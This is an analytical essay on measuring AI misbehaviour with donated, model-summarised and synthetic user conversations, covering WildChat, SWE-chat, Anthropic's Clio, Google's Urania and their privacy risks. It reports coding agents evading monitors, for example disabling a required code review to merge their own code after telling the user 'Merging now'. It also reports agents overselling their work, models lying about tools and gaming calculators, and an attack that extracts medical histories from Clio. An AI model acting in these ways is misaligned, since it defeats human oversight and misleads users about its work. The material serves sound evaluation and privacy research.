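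SWE-chat collects developers' sessions with coding agents. The developers install a logging tool from Entire.io that records each session on a separate branch of their code repository. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public repositories with such a branch and copy the sessions if the repository's licence allows redistribution. The collection grew from 205 repositories in April 2026 to 707 in September.

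*SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, combines SWE-chat sessions with sessions released by small groups of programmers. People also donate conversations privately to a single research team, as Zaman and Garimella's 1,057 participants did with their ChatGPT histories. Fewer people then see the donor's conversations, but other evaluators can't use them to check the team's results.

### What the donors agreed to

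WildChat's users agreed to broader use of their chats than ChatGPT users do by default. They knew that strangers would read their chats, and a replay by an outside evaluator falls well within that permission. LMSYS-Chat-1M's users gave weaker consent because they gave it by accepting the site's terms of use, which many of them probably didn't read.

The developers whose sessions are in SWE-chat chose to turn on the logging tool and put the logs on a public branch. But they installed it to keep track of how their own code was written, and may not have expected anyone to study their agents' misconduct. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) relies on even weaker permission for most of its data. Besides SWE-chat, it uses 14,789 sessions that its researchers found by searching GitHub for the folder where another tool, SpecStory, saves chat histories. Some developers may have uploaded that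 folder without noticing it.

Donors cannot consent on behalf of the other people they mention in a conversation. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found that WildChat users had revealed identifiable information about others as well as themselves. If the pharmacist from Ostley had used the WildChat site, she would have agreed to publication, and whether Marrick's name was published would have depended on the masking software.

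Withdrawing a conversation is also difficult. According to *WildChat 4.8M bucket*, a copy of the dataset's documentation, people who want their data removed must contact the maintainer, identify the conversation by its code and give a reason. The pharmacist would first have to find her chat among several million, and Marrick wouldn't know to look. Removing a conversation from the official version also doesn't remove it from copies people have already downloaded. The licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M lets the publishers demand that users delete their copies, but this works only if those users comply.

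De-identification protects SWE-chat's donors less than it protects WildChat's. Baumann and colleagues remove names and passwords, but the original logs remain on GitHub, where anyone can search for them using a sentence from the masked version.

### How well WildChat predicts real misbehaviour

OpenAI could test how well WildChat substitutes for private ChatGPT conversations because it has access to both. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 random WildChat conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, had the model write a new final reply to each, and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

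On average, the WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat result is better than one might expect from chats two to three years old. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

WildChat is less useful for deciding which of two models behaves better. Comparisons based on it identified the better model only 63.9% of the time, though this is clearly above chance. A regulator could use WildChat to learn that a fault is common, but shouldn't approve one model over another on this evidence alone.

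Sheahan and Carroll's companion analysis has different figures, mainly because it also includes two older models, o3 and GPT-5. The difference is clearest in the categories that cover deception and similar faults.

| Average error for deception and similar faults | Judge sees the model's reasoning | Judge doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, 3 models | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |
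| Sheahan and Carroll, 5 models | 3.6 times | 4.0 times |

If these are simple averages over the same categories, the error for the two added models, o3 and GPT-5, was about 5. If age were WildChat's main weakness, their error should be lower than that of the other three models, because they are closer in time to WildChat.

The right-hand column matters to outsiders, who normally can't read a model's hidden reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average is only slightly worse, and the difference was not statistically significant in the three-model analysis. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the judge has to know about doubts that were in the reasoning but not in the answer.

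Some forecasts were also much worse than the averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of WildChat's predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories they marked as closest to the work of agents, which include lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work and calculator hacking. They don't explain how they calculated this, but given the 95% figure, a few extreme misses must account for most of the difference. WildChat did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, so it can sometimes reveal a fault specific to one model.

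An outside evaluator would probably do worse than these results suggest. OpenAI generated the WildChat replies with the same safety systems as in its production measurements, whereas an outsider has to use the public API and guess at the rest of the production setup. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, differences between the replay and the live product caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues also point out that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations, but only those companies can check this.

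### Ranking models from different companies

Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, which would be hard to do with private data. They asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They didn't give it a list of faults because the companies differ on what counts as misaligned.

Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the tool that stages artificial audits for serious misconduct such as deception and sabotage. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models. This is surprising because Petri pressures models in elaborate invented situations, while WildChat mostly contains short, ordinary requests.

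Sheahan and Carroll offer two interpretations without choosing between them. One is that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave well that carries over to high-stakes situations. If so, an easy test could replace a difficult one. The other is that Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily, so that both methods measure general quality.

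The second reading seems more likely. Hardly any WildChat prompts give a model a chance to sabotage anything, so agreement with WildChat is weak evidence about sabotage. Release dates could also explain much of the match, since any two measures on which newer models do better will rank models in a similar order.

The judge might also favour models from its own company, OpenAI. When the team replaced it with o3, only 5 of 105 pairs changed places, which shows that the ranking is stable. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges could share a bias.

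### Who volunteers

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* compares WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, the topics differ a great deal:

| Share of conversations | WildChat | Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% |
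| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Shopping | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Some of this gap comes from the products. Copilot was attached to a search engine, so people used it to look things up, while WildChat's site was on Hugging Face, which attracts people who already know about AI models. The comparison shows that WildChat differs from ordinary use, but not how much of the difference comes from volunteering and how much from the website.

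Most of the automated requests in WildChat-4.8M, such as large batches of near-identical translation prompts, date from September 2024 or later, so evaluators can't solve the age problem simply by using the newest part of the dataset.

LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models and tend to enter hostile or explicit prompts early. OpenAI's moderation software flagged about 5% of the conversations, and Zheng and colleagues expect that it missed many more. Replaying them would therefore probably overstate how often ordinary users encounter disallowed content. Models might also mistake the replayed conversations for tests. When GPT-5.2 made this mistake with real conversations, a common reason was that users were trying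 out a model's abilities. OpenAI's validation doesn't cover this dataset.

SWE-chat selects for early adopters of a new tool who work in public, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. It also misses many failures, because the tool saves a session only when the developer commits code, and a developer who gives up on the agent's work may commit nothing. The recorded sessions average 73.2 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues estimate that the true average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were abandoned without being recorded and were scored zero.

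### Misconduct in donated coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, shows how much the choice of sessions can change a result. Transluce looked for misconduct by the agents in about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from its own staff. It examined the sessions as they were recorded and didn't replay them with a new model.

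The study covers monitor evasion, which means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's permission, and overselling, which means making the work sound more complete or better tested than it is. A case counts as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences serious. In one severe case, a repository required an approving review before anyone could merge code into the main version. The agent told the user "Merging now", switched off the requirement, merged its own unreviewed code and switched the requirement back on. The code then went live automatically.

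Claude Opus 5 judged each session against detailed written rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol argued the other side of every case marked severe.

| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own |
|---|---|---|
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

A single SWE-chat user accounts for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half. That user's projects had explicit rules about code review, which gave the agents many more rules to break. Without those 41 cases, the rate is still at least 1.1%. At that rate, Transluce's 3,671 sessions would have contained about 40 severe cases, but they contained at most one.

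Differences in opportunity probably explain part of the remaining gap. Transluce notes that many sessions don't require a review, so agents in them have none to evade. A fairer comparison would count only sessions with a check to evade. The gap in overselling is still sixfold, and opportunity explains less of it because nearly every agent reports on its work.

The models may also differ. Opus 4.6 produced almost four-fifths of the SWE-chat sessions judged for evasion. Transluce reports rates by model only for SWE-chat, where Opus 4.6 oversold its work in 34.5% of sessions and the newer Opus 4.7 did so in 17.4%. The second figure is based on only 46 sessions, though, and people may have given the two models different work. If Transluce's staff mostly used newer models, that could explain some of the difference between their sessions and SWE-chat.

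The results also depend on who the users are. AI misconduct researchers may give clearer instructions and catch a false report sooner. Some SWE-chat developers, by contrast, saw an agent override the rules and then gave it more work, which suggests that they didn't mind. The judge counts these cases as evasion unless the user clearly authorised the bypass.

The study can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that volunteers' agents behave worse than other people's. But it shows that relying on a convenient group is risky. If Transluce had looked only at its own staff, it would have concluded that severe monitor evasion almost never happens. The same caution applies to OpenAI's replays of its own employees' coding sessions.

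Transluce's report also shows the privacy problem with SWE-chat. Its chart of severe cases labels each one by username, and two of the labels are email addresses.

### What a better dataset would need

Sheahan and Carroll call for newer public collections that include long sessions, tool use and work spread over several sessions. For coding, SWE-chat already meets an important part of this need. It links sessions to versions of public code, so an evaluator can often restore the files an agent was working on. OpenAI's tool simulator also needed access to such files. *SWE-Together* has turned some of the SWE-chat sessions into tasks that a new agent can carry out with a simulated user.

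SWE-chat is still small. With 18,000 sessions, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing a fault only if it occurs in about one session in 6,000 or more often. That assumes the sessions are independent, but many come from the same few projects, so the fault would have to be more common than that. The collection also changes quickly. Between the April and September releases, the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, so a misbehaviour rate from one release may not hold for the next.

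Publication creates another problem, because developers can train on public conversations. They have already used WildChat to fine-tune models and build benchmarks. A model may answer a prompt it saw in training better than an unfamiliar one, so a developer could raise the model's score without improving anything else. The organisers of a new collection could avoid this by keeping part of it private and letting approved evaluators run tests on it. This would also make it practical for users to withdraw their conversations, since there would be few copies to delete. WildChat's maintainers already restrict the version with toxic conversations, and researchers who want it must explain in detail why they need it, according to *WildChat 4.8M Full*.

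Donors should be able to reread a conversation before releasing it, choose whether to allow publication or only testing, and remove other people's details. The pharmacist might then remove Marrick's name, but more likely she wouldn't donate that conversation at all. WildChat contains some very sensitive chats, so a consent notice doesn't deter everyone, but it probably deters many people with as much to lose as she has.

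Evidence suggests that donors differ from other users, but it doesn't show how much this changes the measured rate of misbehaviour. A developer could measure this by inviting a random sample of its users to donate, then comparing the rate in the donated conversations with the rate in all its eligible traffic. If it published the ratio, outside evaluators could use it to correct their own forecasts. The correction would not account for users who had opted out, because their conversations are missing from the developer's sample too.

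## Letting models read the conversations and publishing only totals

Outsiders can read donated conversations, but they see only what volunteers are willing to share. A developer can instead keep everyone's conversations on its own servers, have models read them, and give people only summaries or counts. Nobody has to reword or mask the conversations first, so they stay realistic.

### How Clio works

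The best-known tool of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024). It processes a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. For the pharmacist from Ostley, it might write "help with a complaint to a professional regulator".
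2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are close together. Hers might join complaints from nurses and care workers.
3. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
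5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still reveals something private.

Analysts see the titles, descriptions and sizes of the groups. Tamkin and colleagues count a detail as private if it points to one person or to a small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people. A description that mentioned pharmacists at Ostley's hospital should therefore fail the last check even if it named nobody.

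In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic's own audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic first used Clio to study what people ask Claude and to look for abuse, and later to help write tests. According to *Clio*, a glossary entry on the system card for Mythos Preview, groups found by the tool informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which tasks the model prefers.

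In 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders choose the questions. Anthropic (2026) reported in August that teams from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only totals and group descriptions. For METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only people who let it use their data to improve its models, but it describes no such limit for the two studies of ordinary chats. Studies that release only totals may therefore be able to include some of the people missing from replays.

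### Google's version with a mathematical guarantee

Clio's privacy depends largely on models following instructions, and nobody can calculate how often they will fail. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) presents an alternative that uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the output.

Urania also groups conversations by meaning, but it adds random noise to its choice of each group's centre and to the group sizes. It skips any group whose noisy size is below a threshold. For each sampled conversation, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. A model then writes each group's description from the most common keywords alone. That model isn't given the pharmacist's conversation, so it couldn't repeat anything she wrote even if it failed to follow its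 instructions.

The strength of the guarantee is given by a number, ε, where smaller means more private. The three noisy stages add up:

ε = ε(centres) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords)

The guarantee protects a single conversation, so it is weaker for someone who has discussed the same illness in fifty of them.

Urania's summaries lose detail because they can contain only what the keywords convey. Liu and colleagues measured their quality against a simplified copy of Clio, since Anthropic had not published Clio's code. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study that applied Urania to people's requests for AI images, evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones when Urania used general, frequent keywords, which is surprising given how much it discards. But in Liu and colleagues' design, language models made the comparisons, and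 a model can give a high rating to a clear general summary that omits the unusual conversations a safety evaluator is looking for.

Differential privacy would barely reduce the accuracy of a measured misbehaviour rate. Suppose a developer checks one reply from each of 200,000 people for lies about tools. At GPT-5.4's rate, it would find about 414. Adding noise with ε = 1 would typically change that count by one or two, while random sampling would change it by about 20. Discovering an unknown fault is much harder. Claims of background work would appear about 17 times in the same sample, so a rule that discards groups smaller than 50 would remove them even if they were all grouped together.

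### OpenAI's search for unlisted misbehaviour

OpenAI has looked for unknown faults by examining conversations individually before grouping the results. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood had worsened. A judge model then assessed whether something ChatGPT did had caused the decline. Conversations with such a decline were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Sheahan does not report the two rates behind this comparison, so it is unclear how many conversations the models must read to find one fault.

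In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking for clarification or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and lost data. A judge reading only the request and the code could easily have missed the problem, which became obvious when the user complained.

The search works less well for faults that users don't notice. Sheahan reports finding some of these faults, but only in conversations where the user's mood had already fallen. The search would probably miss the pharmacist's conversation, because she leaves with her letter and an answer she believes.

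Sheahan tested the judges against labels from human experts. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, at both finding faults and rating their severity. The judges also found known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without instructions on what to look for.

The judges had quoted users' messages as evidence. For publication, Sheahan translated the examples into English, removed the quotations and reworded the judges' explanations to match. Readers can see from these examples what kinds of fault exist, but they can't check whether a judge was fair to the model.

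### Whether machine reading is an intrusion

Anthropic says on a help page that Clio doesn't give Anthropic employees access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific person's behaviour. Richard Posner, then an American federal judge, argued in a 2005 newspaper article about intelligence agencies that a computer sifting through messages doesn't invade anyone's privacy, because it isn't sentient. He also argued that the sifting keeps people from reading most of the messages.

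For chatbot conversations, the argument depends on three premises: no person learns anything about the user, nobody acts on what the model finds, and the output can't hurt anyone. But the judge model might flag a candidate model's reply to the pharmacist as a lie about tools and send it for human review.

A reviewer then opens the conversation to confirm the flag and reads about the pregnancy, the missing stock and Marrick, so the claim that no person learns anything is no longer true. Other users lose some privacy because of the judge's mistakes. If 20 of 200,000 conversations contain a fault, and the judge catches them all but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, reviewers will open about 220 conversations, about 200 of them because of false alarms. The developer could reduce the harm by showing the reviewer only the model's reply and the list of tool calls, which are enough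 to confirm this kind of lie.

Whether anyone acts on the result depends on company policy. A flag for lying about tools concerns the model's behavior, so the pharmacist should be safe. But a search for a model's faults can also turn up suspicious behavior by users. Sheahan's judges were checking for ChatGPT's faults when they found a user asking for help with increasingly intense messages that begged another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. OpenAI notes that using such messages to mislead someone would break its usage policies, which may lead to action against the account. Anthropic used Clio to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam, and banned them. Both companies may be right to do this, but neither can then say that machine reading has no consequences for users. To say that about its safety tests, a developer would have to keep the results from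 the staff who enforce its rules.

Readers can also sometimes work out withheld figures from the published ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The figure for high frustration is withheld because too few people are in that category, but a reader can subtract to find that it is exactly one conversation.

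An attack could reveal much more. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, ran a copy of Clio on their own computers and planted chats designed to make it repeat what someone else had written. The targets were artificial medical chats mixed in with real ones from WildChat. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could learn their medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when the attack produced an answer. The model that checks for leaks missed major ones.

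Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considers the attack impractical against the real service, because it publishes the sampling period only after a study is over, and planted chats would have to be drawn from a huge volume of traffic and then get past human reviewers. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the outputs of the three outside studies and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover a dishonest outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, who knows how a study is designed. This criticism is fair for written descriptions, but a noisy count of flagged replies contains no text to leak, so it would be far less vulnerable to this attack.

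The three premises are nearly true if a developer publishes only noisy counts, never opens a flagged conversation and takes no action against users. In that case, the argument shows that machine reading does very little harm, but not that users agreed to it.

### Errors that nobody can see

Keeping people away from the text also makes the totals hard to check. Anthropic says that in its own pilot, Claude's answers depended on how a question was worded, and bad answers were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The outside teams first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

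If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and has no option for "nothing", Claude will find something wrong in every one. Anthropic also found that descriptions tend to be exaggerated, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". It therefore recommends using fixed categories, rather than these groups, to measure how common a harm is. The original accuracy tests covered the topics of conversations, not judgements about the model's behaviour, so we can't infer from Clio's 94% accuracy how well it would count lies about tools.

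Withheld examples can change what reviewers conclude, as a case from outside user chats shows. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion they could not have reached from the published version alone.

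Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither.

Outside scrutiny can also expose gaps in searches by models. Anthropic had models search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and they found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The transcripts were mostly records of tests and training, but a count of misbehaviour in users' chats could be incomplete in the same way without anyone outside knowing.

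### Whether auditors can reach users' conversations

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The rule about customer data suggests that the researchers might see some, but Anthropic has not said that they may read users' private chats.

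METR's on-site work has so far covered other subjects. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research, using interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Despite this access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined agents used inside the companies.

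SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last point matters most for user transcripts, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to press for the company's most sensitive data.

A secure environment would let auditors check a total without removing any conversations from it. England's OpenSAFELY project does something similar with medical records. Researchers write their programs using dummy data, the programs run on real patients' records, and staff check the results before releasing them. Anthropic's pilot resembles this, except that a model's wrong answer is harder to detect than a mistake in a program.

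An auditor inside such an environment could check a judge model's flags by reading a sample of the flagged replies. If it read 200 and agreed with 180 of the flags, the share of correct flags would be between about 85% and 93%, and outsiders could adjust the published total accordingly. Reading unflagged replies wouldn't reveal how many faults the judge had missed, because missed faults are too rare. Finding none in 300 unflagged replies would show only that the judge had probably missed faults in fewer than 1% of them, or 1,000 per 100,000. The auditor could instead mix in invented conversations with known faults and count how many the judge caught, which would expose no users. This would test the judge, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had supplied a complete sample.

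Legally required audits would not depend on a developer's invitation. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. But requiring an audit doesn't in itself give the auditor a right to read private chats, and an auditor could check whether a company follows its safety procedures without reading any. No arrangement described here is known to have let an outside evaluator read a developer's stored user conversations.

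## Paraphrased and synthetic conversations

A developer could have a model reword users' conversations, or write new ones that resemble them, and give auditors these substitutes instead of the real conversations. The developer might also need substitutes for its own tests, because legitimate interest under the GDPR doesn't cover the use of real conversations if a less intrusive method would work about as well.

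A substitute conversation should be no easier for the candidate model to recognise as a test than a real one, and should lead to misbehaviour at the same rate. It should also keep the rare details that trigger failures, such as an unusual project rule or an unclear request. Realism alone doesn't guarantee the same rate of misbehaviour or preserve those details, as the effect of a single project instruction in Lim and Neo's coding sessions showed.

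### Three versions of the pharmacist's message

Suppose the pharmacist's first message read: "need help wording a complaint to the regulator. im at the hospital in ostley and daniel marrick is taking opiods, stock count was short twice after his nights. im 5 months pregnant and scared ill lose shifts before my leave if this goes badly".

A developer could rewrite it in three ways:

- Software could put labels in place of names, so that the second sentence begins "im at the hospital in LOCATION_1 and PERSON_1 is taking opiods". The rest stays as she typed it.
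- A model could paraphrase the whole message: "Could you help me write a complaint to the regulator about a hospital colleague? I believe he is misusing opioids, as stock was missing after two of his night shifts. I am five months pregnant and worried that my hours will be cut before my leave."
- A model that has learned from many real conversations could write a new one: "I'm a nurse at a large clinic, and I suspect that a coworker is falsifying patient records. Could you please help me draft a professional report to the licensing board?"

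The table sets out what each version would probably keep.

| | Labels for names | Full paraphrase | New synthetic conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and tone | Kept | Lost | Lost, unless the model has learned to imitate them |
| Length | Almost unchanged | Similar here, but often longer | Chosen by the model, and often longer |
| The worry about shifts and leave | Kept | Kept, but calmer | Probably lost |
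| The later question about telling the hospital first | Kept | Kept, if the drafted letter still matches | Present only if the model invents one |
| Tool state | Kept, but a new search for a label finds nothing useful | Kept, if the model rewords tool calls and results consistently | Invented |
| Protection for the pharmacist and Marrick | Weak against anyone who knows them | Weak for the same reason | Much better, if the model copies no combination of facts |

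Even the lightest of these changes can alter the test. Whether the pharmacist must tell the hospital first depends on the country she works in. If LOCATION_1 hides the country, the candidate model may ask where she is instead of claiming to have checked a regulation. That reply would be honest, but the test would no longer measure what the model would have told her. Using a false town name in the same country would avoid this.

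### How labels change a model's answers

In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same benchmark questions with and without names. They replaced each name with a numbered label, used the same label each time the name recurred, and put the names back into the answers before scoring them.

Scores typically fell by less than five percentage points on tests of school science, common sense and following instructions, but by 22 to 47 points on a test in which models had to answer from supplied documents. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, all five models did at least as well with labels. Deußer and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to recall false associations without the names.

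In a smaller test on one model, labels that kept people and places distinct worked much better than a single marker for everything. Telling the model that the text had been anonymised made no difference.

These models are old, and the benchmarks measured accuracy rather than misbehaviour, but the results still give a reason to expect errors in both directions. Labels might make a model less likely to invent facts about a named person and more likely to misreport a document it can no longer follow.

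Williams and colleagues removed identifying information from conversations before using them in their evaluations, so OpenAI's published forecasts include any error this masking causes. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, the model answered de-identified text, whereas the live model had answered the original. Any effect of masking is therefore part of what they call environment-fidelity error, which also includes the effects of different software and tools. They don't separate these causes.

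Masking doesn't seem to make models much more suspicious on average. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test no more often in replays than in real conversations. But many conversations contain no names to mask, so masking could still have a large effect on the few that resemble the pharmacist's.

### What paraphrasing removes

Paraphrasing protects the author less than one might expect. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could link an anonymous conversation to a user whose earlier conversations it held. They used more than 175,000 conversations from WildChat and SWE-chat and treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous. For each anonymous conversation, software looked for the closest earlier conversation by a known user, using numerical representations of meaning like Clio's.

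The attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 known SWE-chat users, and for up to about 10% of known WildChat users. At that setting, it also made at least one false match for 10% of the users whose earlier conversations it didn't have. The attack linked the SWE-chat users even though the team had already removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and repository names.

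Pham and colleagues then tried two kinds of rewriting. One program put every message into a formal style. Another replaced names with labels and smoothed out emoji, unusual capitals and catchphrases. Neither made much difference, probably because the attack could still use what people had written about.

An outside auditor usually lacks the earlier conversations that this attack needs, but the developer has them. A user also counts as found if the attack links any one of their conversations, so a test set with one conversation per person leaves fewer chances to find them. Facts in a conversation can still identify someone without any conversation history, as Xin and colleagues showed with their searches of rewritten WildChat summaries.

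Rewriting removes much of what makes a message look as if a person typed it. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a judge model compare 998 real WildChat messages with a model's reconstructions of them. The judge rated the real message more typical of a user in 63% of pairs and the reconstruction in 12%; the rest were ties. It scored brevity, informality and whether the writer gave all the information up front. It did not decide which message came from a test, so these figures are not realism win rates.

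Together, the two findings suggest that developers should mostly keep the user's spelling and tone and change facts instead. Removing the mention of Marrick's night shifts would protect his privacy more than correcting the misspelling "opiods". Developers might still need to remove a distinctive phrase if the user could have posted it elsewhere.

However, changing facts or improving the prose can remove the cause of a failure. Sheahan's example of the deleted spreadsheet rows began with an ambiguous request. A model asked to paraphrase that request would have to decide what the user meant, and might write "clear the contents of these cells". The candidate model would then have no ambiguity to mishandle. Instructing the paraphrasing model to preserve vagueness might help, but only if it notices that a request is vague.

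### How synthetic users differ from real ones

A newly written conversation offers better privacy because it doesn't have to describe any real person. But language models tend to write like assistants when they play users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 29.0% of people's messages in customer-service conversations were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it played the user. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs.

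*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) likewise reports that simulated users write longer and more readable messages, with fewer grammatical mistakes and much more positive feedback. Real users most often wanted to find information or have the chatbot produce something, while simulated users often asked for advice on methods or for analysis. This difference alone could distort a misbehaviour rate, even if each synthetic message were convincing, because the test would contain the wrong mix of tasks.

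Both studies warn that such users make chatbots look more capable than they are. The same bias could also make a model look safer than it is. A user who supplies every detail leaves the model less to invent, and a user who rarely complains gives it few chances to react badly to criticism.

Simulated users also tend to persist when a real person would give up. Jeong and colleagues asked models to read real eight-turn conversations and predict when the user would stop. GPT-5.4 chose the right turn in 3.9% of the conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. This matters less for deployment simulation, where the candidate model writes only one reply, than for tests that run for many turns. But the earlier turns in a synthetic prefix still have to contain believable reactions to the chatbot's mistakes.

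Emotional conversations may be the hardest to synthesize realistically. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* compared synthetic conversations with real online counselling transcripts. The synthetic ones contained too many clinical facts, such as the severity of depression, and too few details of people's lives. The speakers' emotions also varied less. Counselling sessions are an imperfect stand-in for chatbot conversations, but the comparison suggests a problem for tests of whether a model reinforces delusions or encourages dependence. A sudden change of mood may cause a bad reply, and a synthetic set may contain too few such changes.

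Developers can reduce these differences by training the simulator on real users' messages. *TRACER* (2026) describes a simulator trained this way, and judges flagged only 3.0% of its samples for lacking human imperfections such as typos and unfinished sentences. UserLM, another model trained on real messages, matched real users' behaviour more closely than ordinary chatbots did. It still differed from people in some ways, such as using almost twice as many strings resembling ID numbers per message (4.8 against 2.6).

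Training a simulator on real messages brings back the privacy problem, because the model can memorise a message and repeat it. A simulator trained on the pharmacist's conversation might write about another pregnant pharmacist in a small town, with missing opioids and a colleague who works nights.

### Differential privacy and rare triggers

Differential privacy, the technique behind Google's Urania, has a precise definition. It compares two datasets, *V* and *V′*, that are identical except that one contains a single extra text. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it if, for every set *O* of possible outputs:

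Pr[*M*(*V*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*V′*) ∈ *O*] + *δ*

As with Urania, a smaller *ε* means more privacy. The term *δ* is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by *ε* fails. Either dataset may be the one with the extra text, so the rule limits both increases and decreases in probability.

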